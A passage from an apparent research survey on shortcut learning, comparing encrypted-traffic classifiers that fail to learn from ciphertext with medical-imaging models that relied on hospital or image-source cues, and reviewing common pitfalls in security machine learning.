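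With the full input, ET-BERT averaged 96% and YaTC 90%. Randomising the addresses and ports lowered these averages to 51% and 62%. Hiding the SNI as well changed the scores by at most six more points, partly because the models read a fixed number of bytes and the server name often comes after them. Firefox puts the name earlier in the ClientHello than Chromium does.

The researchers also prepared the data the way the models' designers had, then randomised all the suspect fields at once. ET-BERT's score fell from 91% to 59%, and YaTC's fell from 93% to 68%.

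To test the claim about ciphertext, they gave the models only the encrypted payload. They then replaced every byte, first with a constant and then with a random value, while keeping the payload's length.

| What the model received | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Real ciphertext | 12% | 30% |
| Random bytes of the same length | 12% | 30% |
| A constant value, same length | 12% | 39% |

YaTC did as well on random bytes as on real ciphertext, so the content of the ciphertext wasn't helping it. It did better on constant bytes, probably because the length is easier to detect without noise. When the researchers shortened the input by a quarter and then by half, which hides some differences in length, its score fell from 39% to 35% and then 31%.

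ET-BERT's results are weaker evidence than YaTC's. ET-BERT stayed close to chance even when length was the only clue, so it was poor at detecting anything in this test. Testing two models also can't prove that a third would fail. But the cryptographic argument applies to every feasible model, and YaTC's results match what that argument predicts.

*TrafficMoE* (He, Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes encrypted payloads as "stochastic encryption noise" and processes them separately from the headers so that the noise does not obscure useful signals.

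### What remains readable in a payload

Researchers in this field usually call everything after the TCP header the payload, but not all of it is ciphertext. It includes the ClientHello and ServerHello, and a short readable header on each encrypted record. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) points out that an observer could also read the server's certificate in TLS 1.2, before TLS 1.3 encrypted it. A model can therefore learn from payload bytes without learning anything from the ciphertext.

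Liu and colleagues measured where the learnable structure is. They used mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one byte reduces uncertainty about another. For bytes k positions apart, it is

I_k = Σ P_k(x, y) log₂ [P_k(x, y) / (P_k(x) P_k(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of byte values. P_k(x, y) is how often the value x occurs with y k places later, and P_k(x) and P_k(y) are how often each value occurs regardless of the other. If the two bytes are independent, the fraction equals 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

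In all three of their main datasets, the mutual information between bytes of ciphertext was close to zero at every distance they measured. It was much higher in the readable fields, especially between neighbouring bytes. For example, the header of an encrypted TLS 1.3 record always begins with the byte values 23, 3 and 3, so the first predicts the next two. Measuring pairs of bytes would miss a pattern that involves three or more at once, but sound encryption rules out usable patterns of that kind too.

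To test whether the readable part helps with classification, Liu and colleagues altered the payloads AlignTraffic received from CSTNET-TLS1.3. In separate tests, they scrambled the first payload, scrambled the other four, and altered all five in two ways.

| Change to the payloads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.35% |
| Shuffle the first packet's bytes | 61.14% |
| Shuffle the other four packets' bytes | 89.04% |
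| Shuffle all five packets' bytes | 63.28% |
| Replace all bytes with random values | 60.63% |

Almost all the useful payload content was in the first packet, which often contains the ServerHello. With random bytes in every payload, the model still kept about two-thirds of its accuracy, which must have come from the remaining header fields and packet sizes.

The 29-point drop is only a rough measure of what the handshake fields contribute. The first packet can also contain the header of the first encrypted record, which includes the record's length, and shuffling destroys that too. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model for each change. If they did not, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

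### Pre-training on the readable part

If readable fields have structure, a model could learn it during pre-training, and Liu and colleagues explain why earlier models mostly did not. ET-BERT reads overlapping pairs of bytes, so the bytes a, b, c, d become ab, bc and cd. When training hides bc, the model can copy b from ab and c from cd without learning how bytes depend on each other. This shortcut may help explain why ET-BERT did almost as well from random starting weights. YaTC hides larger blocks, which removes the most informative neighbouring bytes.

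Liu and colleagues made each byte a separate unit in ET-BERT's input and kept the rest of the design. With a frozen encoder, macro-F1 on whole flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3 rose from 11.5% to 48.9%. A second model, which predicts the next byte and learns how to group bytes, scored 58.8%. AlignTraffic combines the two models by training them to produce similar embeddings for the same traffic and different embeddings for different traffic. It scored 64.2% when frozen.

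AlignTraffic with unfrozen encoders beat the best of three simple models by 5.97 to 30.70 points of macro-F1 on four tasks. Liu and colleagues kept all packets of a flow on the same side of the split and hid the 5-tuple, which alone had raised ET-BERT's score by 25 points. "ISCX" below refers to the ISCXVPN2016 recordings made directly or through a VPN.

| Task | Simple model, macro-F1 | AlignTraffic, macro-F1 | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
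|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET-TLS1.3, flows | 58.50% | 89.20% | 30.70 | 12.24 |
| ISCX direct, flows | 69.08% | 83.92% | 14.84 | 4.27 |
| ISCX direct, packets | 68.37% | 74.34% | 5.97 | 6.37 |
| ISCX VPN, packets | 59.35% | 83.36% | 24.01 | 3.30 |

On three of the tasks, accuracy improved much less than macro-F1, so most of the improvement there was probably in the rarer classes. AlignTraffic is also slower than ET-BERT, taking 63 milliseconds to classify an example compared with 18.

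These results are good evidence that pre-training can help with encrypted traffic, which the failure of the earlier models had put in doubt. They do not support the idea that networks learn from ciphertext, since the same researchers found almost nothing to learn there. On single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, however, the best simple model beat every pre-trained model in the comparison, and AlignTraffic's macro-F1 was only 25.0%.

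AlignTraffic's performance elsewhere is less certain. A per-flow split can still put traffic from the same servers and recordings in both the training and test sets, and a ServerHello partly reflects how the server is configured. In a separate test, the model was trained on traffic from one region of China and reached a macro-F1 of 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, compared with 95.4% and 84.0% for a system already in industrial use. These results are encouraging, but the data are private. On another private dataset, of 165 applications, AlignTraffic had an accuracy of 94.5%, but the labels came from readable information in the traffic. If the payloads still contained that information, the model could have relied on it to identify the applications.

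Readable handshakes are also less reliable when someone is trying to hide. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026), a study of the traffic between malware and its operators, notes that malware can send a ClientHello that looks like a browser's. Tor wraps the whole connection, including the handshake, in its own encryption. Of the eight methods Liu and colleagues compared, AlignTraffic had the highest macro-F1 on Tor traffic, at 25.8%.

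## How the case compares with medical imaging

Medical imaging researchers ran into most of these faults several years before traffic researchers did. They train networks to find disease in X-rays, eye scans and photographs of skin, and some of their best scores came from networks that relied on which hospital an image came from, a letter printed on the film or a sign of treatment. They also had a custom of testing networks on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, which could expose this reliance.

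Medical studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from two of the systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana.

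Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so the hospital alone reveals a lot. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals but only 20% of the others. Suppose someone draws one image of each kind at random. In 73% of such pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets the pair right. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess. Its AUC is therefore about

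0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

even though it never looks at a lung. Zech and colleagues, who added this baseline after external review, measured 0.861 on their test set.

The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The cue was therefore available, and two other results suggest that the pneumonia network used it. When the researchers tested that network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Networks trained with a rate of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other did better on new images from the same mix than a network trained with equal rates, but they had no such advantage on images from Indiana.

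The network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either of the hospitals it was trained on, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show a loss of skill. The 0.931 is misleading because it partly reflects the network's ability to tell Mount Sinai patients from NIH patients. The 0.815 is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

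Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available in early 2020, so many researchers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicted the disease perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images were mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and its negatives came from 112,120 NIH images. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so it was not caused by a difference in how the two collections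 defined a case.

Heat maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the collections. The researchers tested this cue by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These results from individual images show that the network reacts to the cues, as the swapped source tag showed for the horse classifier, but they do not show what share of its score depends on them.

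When the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) announced the published version of the study, it said that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators". DeGrave and colleagues had made a weaker claim in their preprint, where they reported that their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and attributed a minority of the models' performance to real signs of disease.

In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) doubted their own network when it reached an AUC of 0.997, because expert radiologists find COVID-19 hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone. They had already cropped the images to the lungs to remove letters and arrows. To find out what other cues remained, they trained a new network on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and images of other pneumonia from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out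 images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.

The perfect score comes from only 30 images, while the 0.38 comes from 947. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, so a score of 0.38 means the network ranked COVID-19 patients below the others more often than above them. The cues that marked COVID-19 in the training data apparently indicated its absence at the new sources.

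Ben Ahmed and colleagues then took both classes from Valencia, where one team had prepared the two collections. The network's AUC was 0.96 on sources it had trained on and 0.63 on others. DeGrave and colleagues trained on the same two collections and also found a large gap. One collection came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they covered different years, so taking both from one region had not removed all the differences between them.

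Further training on 80 images per class from new sources made the first group's model more accurate on images from those sources. But each class again came from its own collection, so the model may only have learned a new shortcut, and heat maps did not show whether it had.

A systematic review of papers from January to early October 2020 found that none of the 62 COVID-19 imaging models it examined in detail was fit for clinical use. It had already excluded 258 other papers for documenting their methods too poorly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable models. Small samples and weak statistics were among the other reasons, so the review doesn't show that all 62 models relied on shortcuts.

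### Chest drains and pen marks

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The tube is visible on later X-rays, and is there because somebody has already made the diagnosis.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks to detect collapsed lungs. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the test had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On images from another hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. They cite an earlier study with a wider gap, 0.94 against 0.77. The lower figures matter more because a patient without a drain may have a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed.

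The gap may also arise because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which could be easier to see. The test did not rule this out by erasing drains from otherwise identical images. However, networks can detect collapsed lungs without the cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) excluded images with drains, which had made up about half of the collapsed-lung images used for an earlier system, and still reports AUCs above 0.94.

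Pen marks are a similar cue in skin photographs, because doctors draw around a lesion before removing it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier test in which a network rated several harmless moles as more serious when they had pen marks beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly identified, dropped significantly.

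The melanoma researchers nevertheless kept marked images in their own data. Every lesion was a melanoma, and the task was to distinguish invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of skin, so a mark could not reveal which lesions were harmless. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking lesions, which would make the marks a cue for this task too.

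### The state of the remedies

Researchers can now correct for a shortcut quite well if they know what it is. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several methods for doing this with networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the answer 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where sex did not predict the answer and on others where the link was reversed.

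| Method | AUC, no link with sex | AUC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Penalty for retaining information about sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and separate embeddings | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations during training until sex no longer predicts the disease. The last method also splits the embedding into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. This added little to rebalancing here but more on eye scans, where the cue was an artificial filter. When the link was reversed, the AUC on those scans was 0.74 without correction, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both.

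These methods need a label for the cue and some examples that contradict it. Müller and Berens kept 5% of such examples in their training data, whereas the early COVID-19 datasets had none. DeGrave and colleagues note that training a network to ignore the source cannot work when the source and the disease coincide completely. The 5G traffic recordings have the same defect, since each contains a single application. That may be why the penalty Sharma and colleagues tried removed no information about the recording.

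Other researchers check a dataset before training on it, much as Sharma and colleagues do with decision trees. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses detectors that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the positive from the negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an open COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, had both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. The method can't rule out shortcuts based on cues for which no detector has been built.

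Asadi and colleagues found that a model can score well on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. But when *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (2026) tested general-purpose models that accept both text and images on hospital X-rays, they averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on findings related to collapsed lung, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Experienced intensive-care doctors averaged 0.77 on good-quality images and 0.99 on poor ones. Their higher score on the poor images probably reflects how few positive cases there were. Because the models received the images, this test measures how well they read X-rays but not whether they ignored them.

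### Matching the cases

| Medical imaging | Encrypted traffic | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or image collection | Capture session | Close for the COVID-19 collections, looser for working hospitals |
| Several images of one patient | Several packets of one flow | Same mistake in splitting, but packets identify their flow more exactly |
| Chest drain | Readable handshake | Partial, because new connections still have handshakes |

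The COVID-19 collections are the closest match to capture sessions. In both cases, the people who assembled the data chose which source supplied each label, and the link between source and label did not hold elsewhere. A working hospital is more like a server address, because its link to the label can persist. If Mount Sinai's patients continue to have more pneumonia than the NIH's, a system that serves both can fairly use the hospital as evidence of pneumonia.

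Having packets from one flow in both the training and test data is like having X-rays of one patient in both. The leak could be much stronger in traffic data. The NIH collection has between three and four images per patient on average, and a network would have to learn to recognise the anatomy they share. A flow can have hundreds of packets, whose counters identify the flow almost perfectly.

Zech, DeGrave, Müller and their colleagues all kept each patient's images in the same split where they could identify patients, as did Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*. Their scores therefore can't show how large the leak would have been if a patient's images had appeared in both training and test data. They do show that large errors remain without that leak, as the session-disjoint tests did for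 traffic. The systematic review of COVID-19 papers found that some public collections were assembled from others, so the leak could return when researchers trained and tested on overlapping images that they believed came from separate sources.

A chest drain is most like the server name (SNI) in datasets that take their labels from it, because each records an answer that existed before the classifier ran. But the patients who would benefit from an early warning don't have a drain yet, whereas the server name and the sizes of handshake messages are still readable in many new connections. A handshake can therefore be fair evidence for a claim about today's traffic, but a drain never shows that a classifier can find undiagnosed patients.

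### Where the comparison breaks down

Traffic researchers have more control over their data than medical researchers, who can't assign diseases to patients to balance a dataset. They can choose what each computer runs, and could record every application on every machine over many sessions, until neither the machine nor the session predicted the label. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did the same for websites and ciphers. Such confounding is therefore harder to excuse in traffic datasets than in the COVID-19 studies, which had only a few hundred positive images and were responding to a pandemic. However, the traffic that is easy to collect is usually scripted in a laboratory. Reliably labelled traffic from real users is scarce because of privacy as well as the effort involved.

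Medicine also has experts who can do the task themselves. Ben Ahmed and colleagues doubted an AUC of 0.997 because they knew how well radiologists perform, whereas traffic researchers have no human standard for comparison. Experts can also guide a network's training. Luo and colleagues had radiologists draw boxes around the signs of disease in the training images. A network trained only on yes-or-no labels had an AUC of 0.93 for fractures on images from its own source, but 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. A network trained with the boxes had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.78 on those collections.

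The boxes may not explain all of the improvement, since the second network also had a different design and received larger images. Its score of 0.67 is also still poor. Nobody could draw such a box in ciphertext, though protocol specifications are a partial substitute for the readable fields. Expert inspection has limits too. Even with heat maps, Ben Ahmed and colleagues were unsure what their retrained network relied on.

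A medical device needs a regulator's approval before doctors can use it routinely. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes testing on separate subsets, such as patient groups or types of scanner, as an important requirement for approval by the US regulator, the FDA. Performance can differ by more than 20% between subsets, and an average can hide this. Network operators can generally install a traffic classifier without comparable approval. But medical regulators control products, so a research group can still publish a model that it never submits for approval.

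Finally, malware writers can copy a browser's handshake to fool a classifier, which has no equivalent in disease. Protocol designers can also change the size of every handshake for unrelated reasons. Medical data do change over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on a set of patients ending in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution ending in January 2022. A hospital can monitor this kind of drift with regular tests, but a traffic classifier may fail overnight after a browser update, or fail only on connections that an attacker has disguised.

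### Did outside validation speed up the correction?

Counting only the years, researchers corrected the problem faster in medical imaging. The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues criticised began to appear in March 2020, and they had made their criticism public by October. In traffic classification, *Deep Packet* used a per-packet split in 2017 and ET-BERT's designers used one in 2022, but Zhao and colleagues did not publish their broad re-test until 2025.

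Outside data made the faults easier to find in medical imaging. Several hospitals had published X-rays with similar disease labels, so a critic could train a model on one collection and test it on another without recruiting patients. Traffic datasets rarely have the same classes, so this test is harder to run. Medicine also had a written standard in PROBAST, a checklist for judging bias in medical prediction models, which calls for validation on outside data, whereas machine-learning researchers commonly accept an 80:20 split of a single source.

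But the custom did not prevent the error. Most COVID-19 papers still included no test on outside data, although Zech and colleagues had published their warning in 2018. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list 15 earlier papers, 14 of which used the same sources for training and testing. In the systematic review, 48 of the 62 papers had only internal tests, and one of the 13 that reported an outside test used data that overlapped with its training set. Papers still report high scores on pooled data. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) reports an F1 of 97.9% on images from 19 countries and cites stable results across its validation subsets as evidence of generalisation. But using images from many sources does not by itself ensure generalisation, because a network can learn to recognise many sources just as it can learn to recognise two.

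A model can pass an outside test and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If either is linked to the disease in both places, a shortcut based on it will still work in the test. Traffic researchers had the same problem with CESNET-QUIC22, where the link between servers and services remained when they tested on a different day.

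Tests on outside data exposed the flaws in the COVID-19 models within months, once somebody ran them. It is much less certain that routine testing on outside data made medicine as a whole quicker to correct itself. The pandemic brought far more scrutiny than traffic classification has ever had, which alone could explain the difference in speed. Comparing medical journals that required outside data with those that did not, over the same years, would give better evidence than comparing two fields.

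## The same errors elsewhere in security machine learning

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) described ten "pitfalls" and found at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Their list, published in the same year as ET-BERT, already included most of the faults at issue when Zhao and colleagues re-tested the traffic classifiers three years later.

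### Earlier warnings

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators seldom used the machine-learning detectors that researchers had been publishing for years. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) summarises their answer: mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning, traffic varies enormously, operators can't easily tell why a detector raised an alarm, and researchers lacked realistic data for testing. A detector could therefore do well in a laboratory but be of little use on a working network.

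Published detectors of malicious Android apps had F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that two kinds of bias commonly inflated such scores. One was an unrealistic mix of apps, for example with far more malware than phone users encounter. The other was training on data from the future. Suppose a family of malware first appears in March 2016, and a researcher randomly splits apps from 2014 to 2017 into training and test sets. The detector may then be tested on the family's first members after training on later ones, which would not have been available to a detector in use that March.

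Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules requiring realistic proportions and time-ordered splits and used them to test three detectors on 129,000 apps from three years. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady.

Website fingerprinting is closely related to traffic classification. An eavesdropper tries to identify which site someone is visiting through Tor from the direction and timing of the packets. Many tests assumed a closed world, in which people visit only the sites on the attacker's list. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) questioned the usual assumptions about users, attackers and the web, and showed that browsing habits, location and browser version affect the results. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) reported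 the first test on genuine Tor traffic. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker watched for five popular sites, but below 80% for 25. The paper concluded that attacks on more than a few sites were probably infeasible.

That conclusion may have gone too far, because the test may have understated the attack. Cherubin and colleagues trained their attack at a Tor exit, the relay where traffic leaves the network. An exit reveals only a site's domain, so all the pages of a site went into one class. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, call this an unnecessary handicap, since an attacker can visit the target pages and record the traffic. They did this and tested several attacks on real background traffic at a guard, the relay a user connects to first. With about ten other visits for every visit to a monitored page, the best attack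 had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%. The visits to monitored pages were still automated, and precision would be lower if they made up a smaller share of all visits.

### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

Arp and colleagues searched ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose 30 that made prominent use of machine learning. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present. They resolved any remaining doubt in the paper's favour. They did not count a pitfall if the authors had corrected for it or had narrowed their claims to allow for it. The reviewers agreed well even before the discussions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

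The table gives the share of papers that had each pitfall throughout, with an example from encrypted traffic.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers | Example from traffic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent real conditions | 60% | Laboratory recordings where each computer runs its own applications |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% | Background traffic with the label of the application on screen |
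| Data snooping (leakage) | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 57% | Per-packet splits |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates classes by an artifact | 20% | Recognising the recording instead of the service |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% | No clear case |
| Inappropriate baseline | Comparisons with simple or existing methods are missing | 20% | Pre-trained models that lose to a random forest |
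| Inappropriate measures | The score hides errors that matter in use | 33% | An accuracy of 91% with a macro-F1 of 37% |
| Base rate fallacy | Authors overlook how rare attacks are | 10% | Malware scores from a dataset where half the classes are malware |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests or discusses practical conditions | 47% | Scores from recorded datasets alone |
| Inappropriate threat model | Authors ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% | Malware that copies a browser's handshake |

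When papers with a pitfall in only some of their experiments are included, 90% of the papers had sampling bias and 73% had leakage. Lab-only evaluation, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version, gives the same figures.

Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 authors from the 30 papers, and 49 replied. All of them agreed that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. The shares in the table add up to nearly the same number, 2.8 per paper. Authors and reviewers agreed less about which pitfalls those were (63% on average), and the replies covered only 13 of the papers.

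A paper with a fault such as sampling bias may still reach the right conclusion, so these figures don't measure how many results are wrong. Thirty hand-picked papers are also too few to give reliable rates for the whole field.

### Traffic findings that fit the list badly

The per-packet split fits the general definition of data snooping because it trains the model on labelled packets from the flows it is tested on, which an operator would not have. But it is not one of the three main kinds that Arp and colleagues describe, which are using the test set before the final evaluation, ignoring the order of events in time, and cleaning data with information from the whole dataset. A researcher can avoid all three and still have packets from the same flow in both training and test data. The split also lets a model use sequence numbers as a shortcut, so a reviewer could record the same mistake as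 both data snooping and shortcut learning, although a per-flow split would fix both.

None of the ten pitfalls covers the mistaken claim that networks learn from ciphertext. The pitfalls concern how researchers collect data, train models and test them, whereas this mistake is in how they explain a score, which can be wrong even when the test is sound.

The drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues found when they switched to a post-quantum key exchange also doesn't fit any of the headings well. The closest is lab-only evaluation, which covers tests that ignore change over time, but designers can't test on a future protocol.

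Server addresses better fit Arp and colleagues' description of spurious correlations, because the researchers acknowledge that a correlation may be spurious in one setting and valid in another, and recommend defining the system's objective in advance.

### Malware detectors that recognised the app store

AndroZoo is a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but among those that at least ten antivirus programs flag as malicious, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who picks apps at random will therefore get most of the benign ones from Google Play and most of the malware from Chinese stores. The early COVID-19 datasets had the same flaw, because their classes also came from different sources.

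To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to the first, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the second. They trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
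|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because ten in every eleven apps were benign and calling every app benign would score 91%. But the classifier using Drebin features missed 15.4% of the malware, up from 3.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the Google Play store.

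The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because malware that gets into Google Play may be better disguised than malware in other stores, which could also make the second task harder. Adding the Google Play address to the Chinese malware and leaving everything else unchanged would test the cue directly.

In another case study, Arp and colleagues examined two programs that identified programmers by their coding style, using entries to a coding competition. Many entrants pasted the same personal template into every answer, whether or not they used it. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy fell by only 6% for one and 7% for the other. The programs had relied heavily on the templates but could be trained to do nearly as well without them.

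### A packet count against 13 neural networks

Kitsune is a neural intrusion detector for small devices. It calculates 115 statistics for each packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose results go to a thirteenth. The networks learn to reconstruct normal traffic, and Kitsune flags traffic they reconstruct badly as suspicious. Its designers tested it on a 119-minute recording of a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine connected devices, such as cameras. The Mirai malware begins to infect the devices after 74 minutes.

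Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets. The rule takes the number of packets in each ten-second window of clean traffic and finds Q1 and Q3, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the counts fall. It then flags any window whose count is outside the range from

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

If Q1 were 200 packets and Q3 were 300, for example, the rule would flag any window with fewer than 50 or more than 450.

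| Detector | AUC | Attack packets found with 0.1% false alarms | Attack packets found with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The recorded Mirai attack flooded the network, and harmless activity seemed to stop as soon as the attack started. This made the attack so easy to detect that the recording could not reveal any advantage of Kitsune's 13 neural networks over a simple rule. Arp and colleagues do not conclude that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks.

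They found a similar result for VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerable code. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker found 82% of the vulnerable snippets, while a linear classifier one-eighteenth its size found 96%.

### Turning a model into a decision tree

A simple baseline can show that a dataset is too easy, but not which cues a particular model uses. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that helps experts identify those cues. Trustee runs the model on many examples and trains a decision tree to reproduce its answers, including the wrong ones. It then keeps only the most important branches so that an expert can read the tree. The tree's fidelity is how closely its answers match the model's. Different samples can produce different trees, so Trustee builds several and keeps the one that agrees best with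 the others.

One model distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic in ISCXVPN2016 almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions matched the model on every test case. Its first question was whether byte 49 was 17 or less. This difference in file format was enough to identify the class, because about 90% of the VPN samples lacked the Ethernet header that the other samples had. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was therefore the protocol number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP), while in the other samples it was part of a computer's hardware address and usually a larger number.

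However, the tree did not fully describe the model. According to the tree, changing the three bytes it used to imitate non-VPN traffic should have made the model misclassify every VPN sample, but the F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.856 when Jacobs and colleagues altered 32 bytes, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The model could evidently use other header cues, though the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. A tree can match all of a model's answers on one dataset and still predict its behavior poorly when the data change.

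The evidence was more direct for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back pieces of its memory. A random forest trained on the popular CIC-IDS-2017 dataset detected it with a perfect F1 score of 1, though the test set had only a few examples. In the recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between messages, which made the attack flows unusually long. When Jacobs and colleagues launched 1,000 new attacks and closed the connection each time, the random forest missed every one and its F1 score fell to 0.

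Another model, trained on the same dataset, relied partly on the time-to-live value. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside, so the two had different time-to-live values. The model had an F1 score of 0.999 on the dataset but averaged 0.28 on traffic from a university campus.

Trustee also supported the suspicion about Kitsune, since the tree it produced used mainly packet volumes. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the Mirai packets out over time, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic.

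Jacobs and colleagues could analyse only models with public code and data, and they warn that their examples do not represent the field. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes how to use such findings by collecting the traffic again each time Trustee exposes a shortcut. In one case, after a time-to-live shortcut was removed, another was found, based on TCP window size. Later models appeared to be free of shortcuts, but the method can't guarantee that they were.

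### The pattern in newer work

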